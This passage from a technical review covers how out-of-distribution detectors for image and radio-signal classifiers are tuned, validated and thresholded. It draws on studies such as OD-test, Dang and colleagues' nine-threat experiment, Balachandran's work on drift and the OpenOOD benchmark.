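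The mean can also hide a failure on a single dataset. A detector with an accuracy of 95% on seven target datasets and 55% on an eighth averages 90%. If its false alarm rate is 5%, 55% accuracy means it catches only 15% of the outliers in the eighth dataset.

A third weakness is that the error bars are 95% intervals calculated as if the 308 triplets gave independent results, which they do not. All the triplets are combinations of nine datasets, only six of which serve as sources. If one source is unusually hard, every triplet that contains it gives a low accuracy, and the calculation counts the same difficulty about fifty times. If all the results for each source moved together, there would be only six independent results. The correct error bars would then be about seven times as wide, because their width shrinks with the square root of the number of independent results. The correct width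 is somewhere between these two extremes. Recalculating each mean with one dataset left out at a time would better show how much it depends on the choice of datasets.

None of this undermines the main finding, because a drop from almost 100% to 68% is far too large to be explained by wider error bars. Small differences between methods, however, could fall within them.

### Tuning without real outliers

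OD-test measures how well a detector identifies outliers it was not tuned on, but developers still need some outliers for tuning. Shafaei and colleagues advise using the widest variety available. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to tune detectors without them.

They first tuned several recent detectors on different outlier sets from the OpenOOD benchmark and compared the results on the same tests. The error rates at the 95% operating point varied so much with the tuning set that the ranking of the detectors could change. So when a paper reports that one detector is better than another, the result may be due to the outliers used for tuning.

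Mondal and colleagues propose using part of the training data as outliers. The developer removes a few classes at random, trains a new classifier on the rest, and treats the images from the removed classes as outliers for that classifier. The developer repeats this with other random choices and picks the detector settings with the highest average AUROC over all the classifiers. The final detector uses these settings with the original classifier, which was trained on every class. For CIFAR-10, Mondal and colleagues removed between one and five of the ten classes and made ten random choices for each number, so they trained 50 extra networks. To decide how many classes to remove, they drew new samples of images and chose the number that did best on them.

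They compared this with two artificial substitutes for outliers, random noise and adversarial images. Adversarial images are in-distribution images with small changes calculated to mislead the classifier. The table shows the AUROC, in per cent, for CIFAR-100 classifiers tested on MNIST digits. KNN scores an image by its distance to training images. The other four detectors alter the numbers in one of the network's later layers before computing a score.

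| Detector | Parameters to tune | Tuned on noise | Tuned on adversarial images | Tuned on held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 1 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 82.6 |
| ASH | 1 | 78.7 | 83.1 | 73.8 |
| ReAct | 1 | 66.3 | 73.0 | 77.3 |
| VRA | 3 | 57.2 | 73.3 | 76.9 |
| PLF | 7 | 51.8 | 76.6 | 78.7 |

The two detectors with several parameters depended most on the tuning data, as one would expect from OD-test. PLF was hardly better than guessing when tuned on noise, and tuning on held-out classes instead raised its result by 27 points. The number of parameters does not fully explain the differences, though. ASH and ReAct have one parameter each, yet ASH's results varied by 9 points and ReAct's by 11, while KNN's barely changed.

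Held-out classes gave the best of the three results in 22 of the 27 combinations of classifier and test outliers for PLF and in 17 for VRA, but in only 4 for ASH. The method is therefore most useful for detectors with many settings.

Mondal and colleagues hoped that settings tuned on held-out classes, which resemble the known ones, would also work for outliers that look very different. A comparison with tuning on the real outliers that OpenOOD supplies for this purpose only partly supports this. On test outliers similar to the known classes, PLF did slightly better when tuned on held-out classes for three of the four in-distribution datasets, but worse for CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 86.8% against 89.7%. On the less similar outliers it did worse for all four, with an AUROC of 91.9% against 95.3% for ImageNet. The real tuning outliers had an advantage here because they came from Tiny ImageNet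 and OpenImage-O, and the test outliers included other images from those collections.

The main drawback is having to train the extra networks. Mondal and colleagues report about half an hour for one experiment on a workstation, but they tested only convolutional networks and expect large language models to need much more compute. Held-out classes also come from the same cameras and collection as the rest of the training data, so they don't represent outliers such as images from a broken sensor.

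### The same transmitter on another day

Outliers used for tuning can mislead even when they come from the same source as the test outliers. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors for Open-Set RF Fingerprinting*, applied the method to radio signals. A classifier can recognise a transmitter by the effect of small hardware imperfections on its signal, and the detector has to notice signals from transmitters the classifier does not know. They used recordings of four base stations on two days, with three stations known to the classifier and the fourth supplying the outliers.

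In one experiment, Mondal and Sundaramoorthi tuned the detectors on the unknown station's recordings from the second day and tested them on its recordings from the first. PLF had an AUROC of 45.0%, which is worse than guessing. When they instead tuned it on held-out classes, without any recordings of the unknown station, its AUROC was 93.2%. The AUROC of ReAct, which has a single parameter, changed much less, from 87.6% to 93.1%. They attribute PLF's failure to overfitting on the tuning outliers.

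There was no such gain when the days were exchanged. PLF's AUROC was 75.7% with the real outliers and 75.8% with held-out classes, while ReAct's was slightly lower with held-out classes (49.7%) than with the real outliers (53.4%). The second day's signals were apparently hard to distinguish from those of the known stations whatever the settings.

A third experiment drew the tuning outliers at random from both days and tested on the remainder. Tuning on only 0.1% of the recordings, about 60 short pieces of signal, brought PLF to 89.6%, and tuning on 30% brought it to 93.5%. The test sets differ, so these figures are not strictly comparable with the 45.0%, but a few dozen examples from both days evidently improved PLF more than a large number from one day. This is also an argument for mixing several known threats in the validation set.

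### Splitting the outliers by class

Some developers also use outliers to train the network itself, as Lee and colleagues did with house numbers. The usual method is outlier exposure, in which the developer continues training the classifier with outliers added. Because this adjusts many weights rather than a few settings, keeping the training and test outliers separate matters even more.

Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues (2025), in *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework*, adapted cross-validation to test a detector on outlier classes it has not seen. Ordinary cross-validation splits all the data at random, so images of the same outlier class would end up in both the training and test sets, and the test would include classes the detector had already learned. Their scheme divides the in-distribution images so that every part contains all the known classes in the same proportions, but assigns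 each outlier class as a whole to one part. With 100 outlier classes and five parts, for example, the network trains on 80 of the classes and the test uses the other 20. This happens five times, with a different 20 each time.

If the classes form a hierarchy, the scheme takes some outliers from each larger group. For a classifier trained on several breeds of dog, a test with only birds as outliers would be too easy, so the scheme includes dogs of other breeds, which the detector has to tell from the known ones.

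To check the scheme, Urrea-Castaño and colleagues built a reference by repeating the whole experiment 100 times with random splits, for eight detectors and 11 pairs of datasets, and recording which detectors differed significantly. They then ran the cross-validation ten times. For the detection rate at a 5% false alarm rate, the cross-validation found a difference that was in the reference in 9.86 of the ten runs on average. It found a difference that was not in the reference in an average of 1.0 of the ten runs. For other measures and a stricter significance level, the average for differences in the reference was between 8.0 and 9.84 runs.

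Cross-validation gives nearly the same ranking as 100 random repetitions with much less computation. But both procedures draw their training and test outliers from one dataset, so their agreement is not evidence about outliers from other datasets. The reference results suggest how much the source of the outliers could matter. The table gives the percentage of outliers that the energy score caught at a 5% false alarm rate with a CIFAR-100 classifier. In the last row, the known classes and the outliers both come from CIFAR-100.

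| Outliers | Without outlier exposure | With exposure to other classes from the same dataset |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 16 | 97 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 33 | 97 |
| CIFAR-10 | 15 | 27 |
| Other CIFAR-100 classes | 34 | 36 |

Exposure to some digits taught the network to detect other digits, unsurprisingly, since all digits differ from colour photographs in the same obvious ways. Tiny ImageNet is a better test because, like CIFAR-100, it contains photographs of everyday things. However, its images have four times as many pixels, and the network may have learned to recognise their sharpness. When the outliers were as small as the known images and similar in style, exposure to some outlier classes helped little in detecting the others.

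Keeping outlier classes apart prevents one kind of leak, but the network can still learn the look that images in a dataset share. The binary classifier of Shafaei and colleagues was almost perfect until the outliers came from a third dataset, and a network that catches 97% of unseen digits may fail in the same way. The tester can easily combine the two schemes by assigning whole datasets to the parts, instead of classes, so that every test uses a dataset the network has seen no part of.

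## Choosing what goes into the validation set: an experiment with nine threats

A tester who has collected several kinds of outlier must still decide which of them, if any, to use to set the threshold. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) compared four validation sets using the same detectors and test data.

### Twenty-four monitors

Dang and colleagues studied image classifiers with a monitor, a detector that accepts or rejects each prediction. The in-distribution data come from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. They used two trained networks for each dataset, a DenseNet and a ResNet. These classify 92% to 93% of the test images correctly on CIFAR-10, 73% on CIFAR-100 and 88% to 89% on SVHN.

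Each network has four monitors, one for each score: the maximum softmax probability, the energy score, the Mahalanobis distance and Outside-the-Box. Outside-the-Box compares the values in the network's last layer before classification with the ranges they covered in training. Three collections, two networks and four scores make 24 monitors.

Each monitor faces nine threats:

- three collections with new classes, which for CIFAR-10 are CIFAR-100, SVHN and the LSUN scenes
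- three changes to the images, namely strong brightening, pixelation and blur
- three attacks (FGSM, PGD and DeepFool), which are algorithms that produce adversarial images.

Dang and colleagues tested each threat separately because a system is unlikely to face several at once and a combined test would hide which ones a monitor misses.

In this experiment, the monitor should reject the inputs that the classifier gets wrong, whether or not they are outliers, as Guérin and colleagues proposed. The classifier gets 27% of the ordinary CIFAR-100 test images wrong, so the monitor should reject those too. Every image of a new class counts as an error. A false alarm is a correct prediction that the monitor rejects, and a miss is an error that it accepts.

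### Four validation sets

Dang and colleagues picked one threat as the target and randomly split its images and the in-distribution test images into two halves each. The second halves always formed the test set. The validation set contained the first half of the in-distribution images and, depending on the approach, images from some of the threats.

| Validation set | In-distribution images | Target threat | Eight other threats |
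|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution only | First half | – | – |
| With the target | First half | First half | – |
| With other threats | First half | – | All |
| With both | First half | First half | All |

Each threat took its turn as the target. With 24 monitors, nine targets and four validation sets, this made 864 runs.

The second approach corresponds to two-dataset evaluation and is for a tester who knows what the system will face, for example from a safety analysis. The third resembles OD-test, but it pools eight threats, while OD-test uses one dataset at a time.

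The blurred, brightened and attacked images are presumably altered copies of the in-distribution test images, so the validation and test sets may both contain versions of the same photograph. This would be a concern for a detector with many settings, but a single threshold can hardly overfit to individual photographs.

### Searching for the threshold

The search tries every useful threshold.

1. Calculate the score of every validation input and note whether the classifier labelled it correctly.
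2. Sort the inputs by score.
3. Choose a measure of how well a threshold separates errors from correct predictions.
4. Calculate this measure with the threshold at each position in the sorted list.
5. Find the position with the highest value.
6. Set the threshold slightly above the score at that position.

Dang and colleagues used two measures. Let TP be the number of errors that the monitor rejects, FN the errors it accepts, FP the correct predictions it rejects and TN the correct predictions it accepts. Then:

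- recall = TP / (TP + FN), which is the detection rate
- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of rejections that are justified
- specificity = TN / (TN + FP), which is one minus the false alarm rate
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)
- g-mean = √(recall × specificity)

They began with F1, the more common choice. In 116 of the 864 runs, it led to a threshold so low that the monitor rejected every test input.

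This happens because F1 depends on the proportion of errors in the data. Suppose a validation set contains 900 errors and 100 correct predictions, and a reasonable threshold rejects 85% of the errors and 20% of the correct predictions. TP is then 765, FN is 135 and FP is 20, so F1 is 1,530/1,685, or 0.91. A threshold below every score rejects everything, which gives TP = 900, FN = 0 and FP = 100, so F1 is 1,800/1,900, or 0.95. Rejecting everything gives a higher F1 because there are so few correct predictions to lose.

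| Measure | Data | Reasonable threshold | Reject everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 900 errors, 100 correct | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| F1 | 500 errors, 500 correct | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| g-mean | Either | 0.82 | 0 |

If the test set contains equal numbers of errors and correct predictions, the same decision looks very poor. The proportion of errors doesn't affect the g-mean, because recall depends only on the errors and specificity only on the correct predictions. Rejecting everything makes the specificity zero, so the g-mean is also zero.

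Validation sets with other threats, like the one in this example, consisted mostly of errors, while those with only in-distribution images consisted mostly of correct predictions. Dang and colleagues tried two remedies for this imbalance. They either replaced F1 with the g-mean or kept F1 and used over-sampling, which repeats examples from the smaller group until the two groups are of similar size.

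Over-sampling did not help when the validation set included the target threat. Plain F1 then gave a higher F1 on the test set than the over-sampled version did. The validation and test sets contained errors in the same proportion, so there was no mismatch for over-sampling to correct. F1 is therefore a reasonable measure for a tester who knows how common errors will be in use, but testers rarely know this.

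### Results for the four sets

For each of the 216 combinations of monitor and target threat, Dang and colleagues ranked the four validation sets by the test performance of the resulting thresholds, then compared the average ranks.

The validation set with the target threat gave the best results on every measure. This agrees with the results of OD-test and is unsurprising, because that validation set resembles the test set most closely.

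Adding the other eight threats removed this advantage, and the combined set did no better than the set with only those eight. The target had little influence in the combined set, where its first half makes up only 6% of the threat images if all the threats have equally many images.

When the tester didn't know the target threat, adding other threats to the validation set improved the threshold with over-sampled F1 but made it worse with the g-mean. Dang and colleagues then compared the better setup for each measure, which was the g-mean with only in-distribution data and over-sampled F1 with other threats added. The g-mean setup gave a higher g-mean on the test sets, and F1 did not differ significantly. They therefore recommend using only in-distribution data with the g-mean when the threat is unknown.

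Shafaei and colleagues' advice to use the widest variety of outliers applies to tuning detectors that can overfit to one kind of outlier. Dang and colleagues instead kept the scores fixed and adjusted only the threshold, which has little capacity to overfit but depends directly on where the validation scores lie.

### Why mixed threats misplace the threshold

In one case that shows what can go wrong, the monitor uses the Mahalanobis distance with a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, and the target is FGSM. The score never changes, so the AUROC on the test set is 84.8% throughout. The table gives the miss and false alarm rates, in per cent, at the thresholds from three of the validation sets.

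| Validation set | Misses (F1) | False alarms (F1) | Misses (g-mean) | False alarms (g-mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution only | 2.9 | 45.1 | 9.1 | 31.9 |
| With the target | 9.1 | 31.9 | 12.1 | 28.7 |
| With other threats | 6.3 | 35.1 | 38.7 | 15.7 |

The F1 columns are for the over-sampled version. With the g-mean, adding other threats quadrupled the miss rate compared with using in-distribution data alone.

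The eight other threats spread the scores of both the correct predictions and the errors. Some altered photographs look very different from the training data, but the classifier still labels them correctly, so some correct predictions now have very high scores. Some attacks change an image too little for a person to notice but still cause an error, so some errors now have low scores. The two groups overlap more than they do in the test set. The g-mean search raised the threshold to accept the high-scoring correct predictions, but this also let through many FGSM images. The F1 search lowered the threshold slightly to catch the low-scoring errors.

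In-distribution data alone worked nearly as well as the target here, probably because FGSM images closely resemble the originals. Dang and colleagues chose this case because it agreed with the overall results and the validation sets differed as much as possible, so it explains a mechanism but does not show how large the effect usually is.

### The 95% rule

Dang and colleagues also tested the common rule of accepting 95% of correct predictions. Its thresholds gave lower F1, g-mean and recall than the g-mean search for all four validation sets, but higher precision and specificity.

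This result nearly follows from the definitions, because a search that maximises the g-mean on validation data should also do well on the g-mean in testing. But the g-mean gives roughly equal weight to a percentage point of recall and one of specificity, and few users would agree with that. In the CIFAR-10 case, the threshold with the best g-mean rejected 29% of correct predictions. A drone that has to abandon that many correct decisions may be of no use, even if the monitor catches 88% of the errors.

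The 95% rule also sets the false alarm rate for ordinary inputs in advance, whereas under the g-mean search that rate depends on which threshold gives the best balance. A tester with a limit on false alarms should therefore keep the rule, perhaps with a figure other than 95%, and use the g-mean only if both errors are about equally serious.

### How strong the evidence is

For most comparisons of two approaches, Dang and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. It takes the difference between the approaches in each of the 216 combinations, ranks the differences by size and checks whether differences in one direction dominate. Many of the p-values are tiny. For the recommended approach against other threats with over-sampled F1, the p-value for the g-mean is 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Several others are about 3 × 10⁻³⁷, which is roughly the smallest value the usual approximation can give for 216 pairs,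 so in those comparisons nearly every combination favoured the same approach.

However, the test assumes that the 216 differences are independent, and, like the triplets in OD-test, they are not. They come from only six trained networks and three image collections, and two of the four scores use the same classifier outputs.

The square-root rule used for OD-test's error bars gives a rough estimate of the effect. A p-value of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ corresponds to a result 6.3 standard deviations from the average expected by chance. If the nine results for each monitor always moved together, there would be only 24 independent results, so the distance would fall to 2.1 standard deviations and the p-value would rise to about 4%. In the extreme case, if all 36 results for each network moved together, the distance would be 1.05 standard deviations and the p-value about 29%.

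A claim about image collections in general would rest on a sample of three collections. Even if all three showed a difference in the same direction, an exact Wilcoxon test could not give a p-value below 25%.

The tests also show how consistently one approach beat another, but not by how much. The advantage of having the target in the validation set is still credible, because theory predicts it. The preference for in-distribution data over a mixture of other threats is less certain, because it depends on the measure and perhaps on this particular mixture. Dang and colleagues suggest that threats from a narrower category, such as attacks alone, might work better against a new threat of the same category.

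### Misclassified inputs as stand-ins for outliers

Testers who want outliers in the validation set but do not know which ones the detector will face have to use substitutes. Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues build this into Operational Open-Set Accuracy, a metric for open-set recognition, in which a model classifies inputs from known classes and rejects the others. The tester sets the threshold on a validation set of known inputs and substitute unknown ones, then applies it unchanged to the test set. Cruz and colleagues introduced the metric because many recent evaluations had tuned the threshold on the test set.

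DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, used in-distribution validation images that the classifier gets wrong in place of outliers, so they needed no extra images. They chose the threshold that best separated these from the correctly classified images, then used it to detect outliers.

They tried this with the maximum softmax probability and with their own score, a confidence between 0 and 1 that the network produces as an additional output. Training mixes the correct answer into the network's prediction, using more of it when the confidence is low, but also penalizes low confidence. Low confidence therefore reduces the total loss only on images the network would otherwise get wrong.

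The in-distribution data were CIFAR-10, and the outliers were a mixture of Tiny ImageNet, LSUN and iSUN images. The table shows the average of the false alarm and miss rates, in per cent, for thresholds chosen using real outliers and for thresholds chosen using misclassified images.

| Network | Softmax, real outliers | Softmax, misclassified | Learned confidence, real outliers | Learned confidence, misclassified |
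|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 11.6 | 11.8 | 10.9 | 12.7 |
| Wide ResNet | 12.4 | 12.5 | 9.7 | 10.6 |
| VGG13 | 11.7 | 12.3 | 9.1 | 10.8 |

Choosing the threshold on misclassified images instead of real outliers made results worse by 0.1 to 1.8 points. For the DenseNet, this reversed the ranking of the two scores. Learned confidence was better than the other score with the threshold from real outliers, but worse with the one from misclassified images. Comparing the scores at their best thresholds would not have shown this reversal.

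In every test, using the misclassified images gave more false alarms and fewer misses than using the real outliers. Dang and colleagues in effect used the same method when they chose a threshold on an in-distribution validation set, except that their aim was to detect errors. Their CIFAR-10 case shows a similar pattern. Ordinary errors had scores close to those of correct predictions, so the threshold from in-distribution data was lower than the one from the target threat.

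The method assumes that outliers score at least as high as the in-distribution inputs that the classifier gets wrong. This is plausible for photographs of unfamiliar things, but not guaranteed. A classifier may have low confidence on a blurred cat and high confidence on a kind of object that was not in its training data. A threshold that separates the low-confidence cases will then miss the object. The validation data contain no outliers, so they cannot reveal this failure.

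An accurate classifier also makes few mistakes that can be used to set the threshold. DeVries and Taylor's networks misclassified between 3% and 5.5% of the CIFAR-10 test images, so they would misclassify only about 30 to 55 of 1,000 validation images.

*Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025) still uses this idea, in a system that predicts the quality of arc welds. The threshold is the one that best separates correct from wrong predictions on validation data, and it is then applied to the test data. This is a natural choice for a factory that can inspect its welds, since the inspections provide the labels. But whether the threshold also separates familiar from unfamiliar welds depends on the same assumption.

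### Unlabelled data from deployment

A deployed system receives the outliers that actually occur, unlabeled and mixed with ordinary inputs. *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues, 2022) mainly uses such data to train detectors, but also shows in theory how to use them for validation.

Let π be the unknown share of outliers in the deployment data. The detector accepts some of the outliers and most of the ordinary inputs, so:

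share of deployment data accepted = π × miss rate + (1 − π) × (1 − false alarm rate)

The tester first uses in-distribution validation data to set every candidate detector to the same false alarm rate. The second term is then the same for all of them, so the tester can find the detector with the lowest miss rate by choosing the one that accepts the fewest deployment inputs, without knowing π or identifying any outliers.

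Suppose 10% of 10,000 deployment inputs are outliers, and two detectors both have a false alarm rate of 5%. Each accepts 8,550 of the 9,000 ordinary inputs. If the first detector accepts 8,800 inputs in total, 250 of them are outliers, and its miss rate is 25%. If the second accepts 9,000, its miss rate is 45%. The tester sees only the totals but can rank the detectors from them.

For a single score, this method gives the same threshold as using in-distribution data alone. Lowering the threshold always reduces the number of accepted deployment inputs, so the search lowers it until false alarms reach the allowed limit. The deployment data only help choose between different scores or settings.

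Katz-Samuels and colleagues assume that the ordinary inputs in deployment have the same distribution as the validation data, and that the scores are continuous, so that a threshold can meet the false alarm limit exactly. Under these assumptions, they show that, with high probability, the chosen detector's miss rate exceeds the best available one by at most a term that is proportional to 1/π and shrinks as the two samples grow. The result applies to future outliers only if they resemble the ones in the deployment data.

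That factor matters when outliers are rare. With 1,000 deployment inputs, chance shifts the accepted share by about one percentage point. That shift corresponds to ten points in the miss rate if 10% of the inputs are outliers, but to 100 points if only 1% are, and the comparison is then worthless.

A small difference in false alarms has a similar effect. In the example with 10% outliers, a detector whose false alarm rate in deployment is 6% instead of 5% accepts 90 fewer ordinary inputs, which makes its miss rate look nine points lower. The method could therefore favour a detector because it raises more false alarms. Katz-Samuels and colleagues validated on known outliers in their own experiments, so they did not test the procedure in practice.

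### When ordinary inputs change too

In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) drops the assumption that ordinary inputs stay the same and sets the threshold using unlabelled deployment data. The experiments cover 96 settings with images, text and documents. Thresholds set on the training data to give a 10% false alarm rate produced an average rate of 19.4%. Balachandran attributes the excess to drift, a change in the in-distribution data between training and testing, but some of it may come from setting the threshold on data the model was trained on.

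The proposed remedy sets the threshold on the deployment data, but flags few enough inputs that the false alarm rate would stay within its limit even if every flagged input were ordinary. Suppose the limit is 10%, and at most 5% of 10,000 inputs are outliers. At least 9,500 are then ordinary, so the detector may flag the 950 inputs with the highest scores, since 950 false alarms would be at most 10% of the ordinary inputs. The full procedure also estimates the largest plausible share of outliers and adds a margin for chance variation.

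In all 1,695 tested cases with drift, the false alarm rate stayed within the limit, averaging 4.2%. Staying within the limit lowered the detection rate to a median of 67% of what a tester with full knowledge could achieve.

Balachandran proves that some loss is unavoidable without labels. For example, if 500 of the 10,000 inputs are outliers whose scores look exactly like the highest 10% of ordinary scores, they and 950 of the 9,500 ordinary inputs form a group of 1,450 high-scoring inputs. The same scores could occur with no outliers if the ordinary inputs had drifted so that 1,450 of them scored high. A detector that must stay within the 10% limit in both cases can flag at most 1,000 inputs. Since it cannot distinguish the outliers from the rest of the group, it can catch at most 1,000/1,450 of them on average, or 69%.

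Letting the detector label the data itself does not solve the problem. Some detectors keep a collection of supposed outliers and add the most unusual deployment inputs to it. When real outliers were rare and arrived in bursts, ordinary inputs soon made up more than 90% of this collection, and the average AUROC was 16 points lower than for the same detector without updates. If people can label even a random sample of the high-scoring inputs, the tester is much better off, because the sample shows whether those inputs are mostly outliers or mostly ordinary inputs that have changed.

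## Measuring one threshold against several test sets: the OpenOOD benchmark

A deployed detector has one threshold but may encounter many kinds of outlier, so a tester who has measured the miss rate for each kind must still decide how to summarise the results. The OpenOOD benchmark tests each image detector on five or six outlier sets. Its leaderboard page, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), still lists version 1.5, from June 2023, as the current release. *OpenHAIV* (2025) mentions an extension, OpenOOD-VLM, for networks that match images with text.

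### The test sets and the tuning data

Zhang and colleagues divide the test outliers into near sets, which are harder to tell from the in-distribution data, and far sets, which are easier.

| In-distribution data | Near outliers | Far outliers | Outliers for tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 1,000 images from 20 other Tiny ImageNet classes |
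| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | The same 1,000 images |
| ImageNet | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | 1,763 other images from OpenImage-O |

SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 classes of ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet. NINCO has 5,879 hand-picked images. A fourth benchmark uses 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes as in-distribution data and the same outliers.

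A developer may tune a detector using the training images, some in-distribution validation images (1,000 for each CIFAR collection and 5,000 for ImageNet) and the outliers in the last column. OpenOOD's software tries the detector's possible settings on the validation data and keeps those with the highest AUROC. OD-test would not allow these outliers, because they come from the same collection as one of the test sets.

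OpenOOD provides a separate collection of outliers for training the network, except with ImageNet, where Zhang and colleagues found it hard to avoid overlap with the test sets. For CIFAR-100, these training outliers resemble Tiny ImageNet, one of the near sets. Outlier exposure reached an AUROC of 88.3% on the near sets, the highest of any method, but its AUROC of 81.4% on the far sets was lower than that of several detectors trained without outliers.

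The benchmark defines "near" and "far" differently for CIFAR and ImageNet. For the CIFAR collections, Zhang and colleagues grouped the test sets by content. The near sets show particular objects, as CIFAR does, while the far sets show digits, textures or scenes. For ImageNet, they grouped the sets by how well existing detectors had done on them, so those detectors' worse results on the near sets are to be expected.

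Two other benchmarks add ImageNet photographs with noise, blur or an unusual style to the in-distribution test images, and the detector should accept these too. Adding them lowered the AUROC of most detectors by more than 10 points on the near sets for the full ImageNet. A threshold that works for clean photographs would therefore probably cause many more false alarms on altered ones.

### Results set by set

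Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, ran 23 detectors on these sets. The table gives the percentage of outliers that each of four detectors missed when its threshold accepted 95% of in-distribution images. KNN measures the distance to training images. MDS++ is the Mahalanobis score, computed after scaling every image's feature vector to the same length. PRISM, the researchers' own detector, combines features from early and late layers of the network.

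| In-distribution data | Outliers | Maximum softmax probability | KNN | MDS++ | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (near) | 61 | 51 | 56 | 54 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet (near) | 57 | 45 | 53 | 51 |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST (far) | 47 | 35 | 28 | 13 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (far) | 53 | 48 | 33 | 26 |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures (far) | 55 | 41 | 29 | 19 |
| CIFAR-10 | Places365 (far) | 56 | 43 | 50 | 49 |
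| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 (near) | 80 | 81 | 87 | 89 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet (near) | 75 | 74 | 84 | 82 |
| CIFAR-100 | MNIST (far) | 88 | 83 | 76 | 46 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN (far) | 79 | 70 | 60 | 41 |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures (far) | 81 | 75 | 54 | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | Places365 (far) | 79 | 78 | 81 | 81 |
| ImageNet | SSB-hard (near) | 86 | 91 | 69 | 83 |
| ImageNet | NINCO (near) | 76 | 78 | 60 | 70 |
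| ImageNet | iNaturalist (far) | 60 | 71 | 49 | 36 |
| ImageNet | Textures (far) | 71 | 22 | 23 | 9 |
| ImageNet | OpenImage-O (far) | 67 | 63 | 54 | 43 |

No detector did best on every test set. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, PRISM missed far fewer texture images than the maximum softmax probability did, but more CIFAR-10 images. Results also varied within the benchmark's groups. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, PRISM missed nearly as many Places365 scenes as near outliers, even though Places365 is in the far group.

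These results are for ResNets, and stronger networks do better. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 detectors with EVA02-L, a recent ImageNet classifier. The lowest miss rates were 5.8% on OpenImage-O, 16.9% on NINCO, 21.2% on Textures and 33.1% on SSB-hard. Each figure is for the detector that did best on that set, so together they don't describe any one system. Textures, a far set, was harder than NINCO, a near one, partly because some of the texture photographs contain ImageNet objects.

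### A different threshold for each set

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object that researchers usually treat each pair of in-distribution and outlier datasets as a separate problem. The results for each pair can then imply a different threshold, but a deployed system has only one.

OpenOOD's version of FPR@95 has this problem, because its threshold for each test set is the one that catches 95% of that set. Suppose that catching 95% of digits requires a threshold of 0.6, which gives 8% false alarms, and catching 95% of scenes requires 0.3, which gives 40%. The results table will list both rates, but a system with one threshold can have only one false alarm rate. If the developer chooses 0.6, the rate is 8% and the detector misses more than 5% of the scenes.

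Accepting 95% of in-distribution inputs gives one threshold for all outlier sets, but that threshold depends on which in-distribution inputs the tester uses to set it. Rozumnyi and colleagues used the in-distribution test images, so their false alarm rate is set to 5% by construction rather than measured. Novello and colleagues have applied conformal corrections to OpenOOD results to account for the limited number of in-distribution images.

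To show how much a shared threshold matters, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested two CIFAR-10 detectors, ODIN and SNGP, the second of which replaces the classifier's last layer with a statistical model that accounts for distance from the training data. They set the threshold in two ways, by accepting 95% of in-distribution images and by making the false alarm and miss rates equal with CIFAR-100 as the validation outliers. All figures are percentages.

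| Detector | How they set the threshold | False alarms | Tiny ImageNet missed | LSUN missed | SVHN missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 95% acceptance | 5.0 | 4.3 | 11.4 | 50.9 |
| ODIN | CIFAR-100 | 19.6 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 17.0 |
| SNGP | 95% acceptance | 5.0 | 14.1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| SNGP | CIFAR-100 | 16.2 | 3.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

With a threshold chosen for the house numbers in SVHN, ODIN had false alarm and miss rates of 18.5% each. At the shared threshold, which gives 5% false alarms, it missed half of the house numbers. With the threshold from CIFAR-100, it missed 17% of them but flagged almost a fifth of all ordinary images.

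### The area under the threshold curve

A second objection is that the usual measures do not show how carefully a developer has to place the threshold. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary detectors. They argue that a developer may well prefer the first, even though the second is better on every standard measure. The first gives most in-distribution images scores far from those of most outliers, so its error rates change only slowly as the threshold moves.

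Their remedy is the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), for scores between 0 and 1. The tester plots the false alarm rate and the miss rate against the threshold and averages the areas under the two curves:

AUTC = (area under the false alarm curve + area under the miss curve) / 2

A perfect detector that gives every in-distribution input a score of 0 and every outlier a score of 1 has an AUTC of 0. A detector that cannot tell them apart has an AUTC of 0.5.

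The area under the false-alarm curve is the mean in-distribution score. An in-distribution input with a score of 0.3, for example, causes a false alarm at every threshold below 0.3, so it contributes 0.3 to the average. The area under the miss curve is one minus the mean outlier score, because an outlier with a score of 0.8 is missed at every threshold from 0.8 to 1. The AUTC therefore depends only on the difference between the two means.

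Suppose detector A gives two in-distribution inputs scores of 0.1 and 0.2, and two outliers 0.8 and 0.9. Detector B gives the same four inputs 0.48, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.52. Both have an AUROC of 100%, but the AUTC is 0.15 for A and 0.485 for B. The difference matters because a small error in placing B's threshold would make it misclassify inputs.

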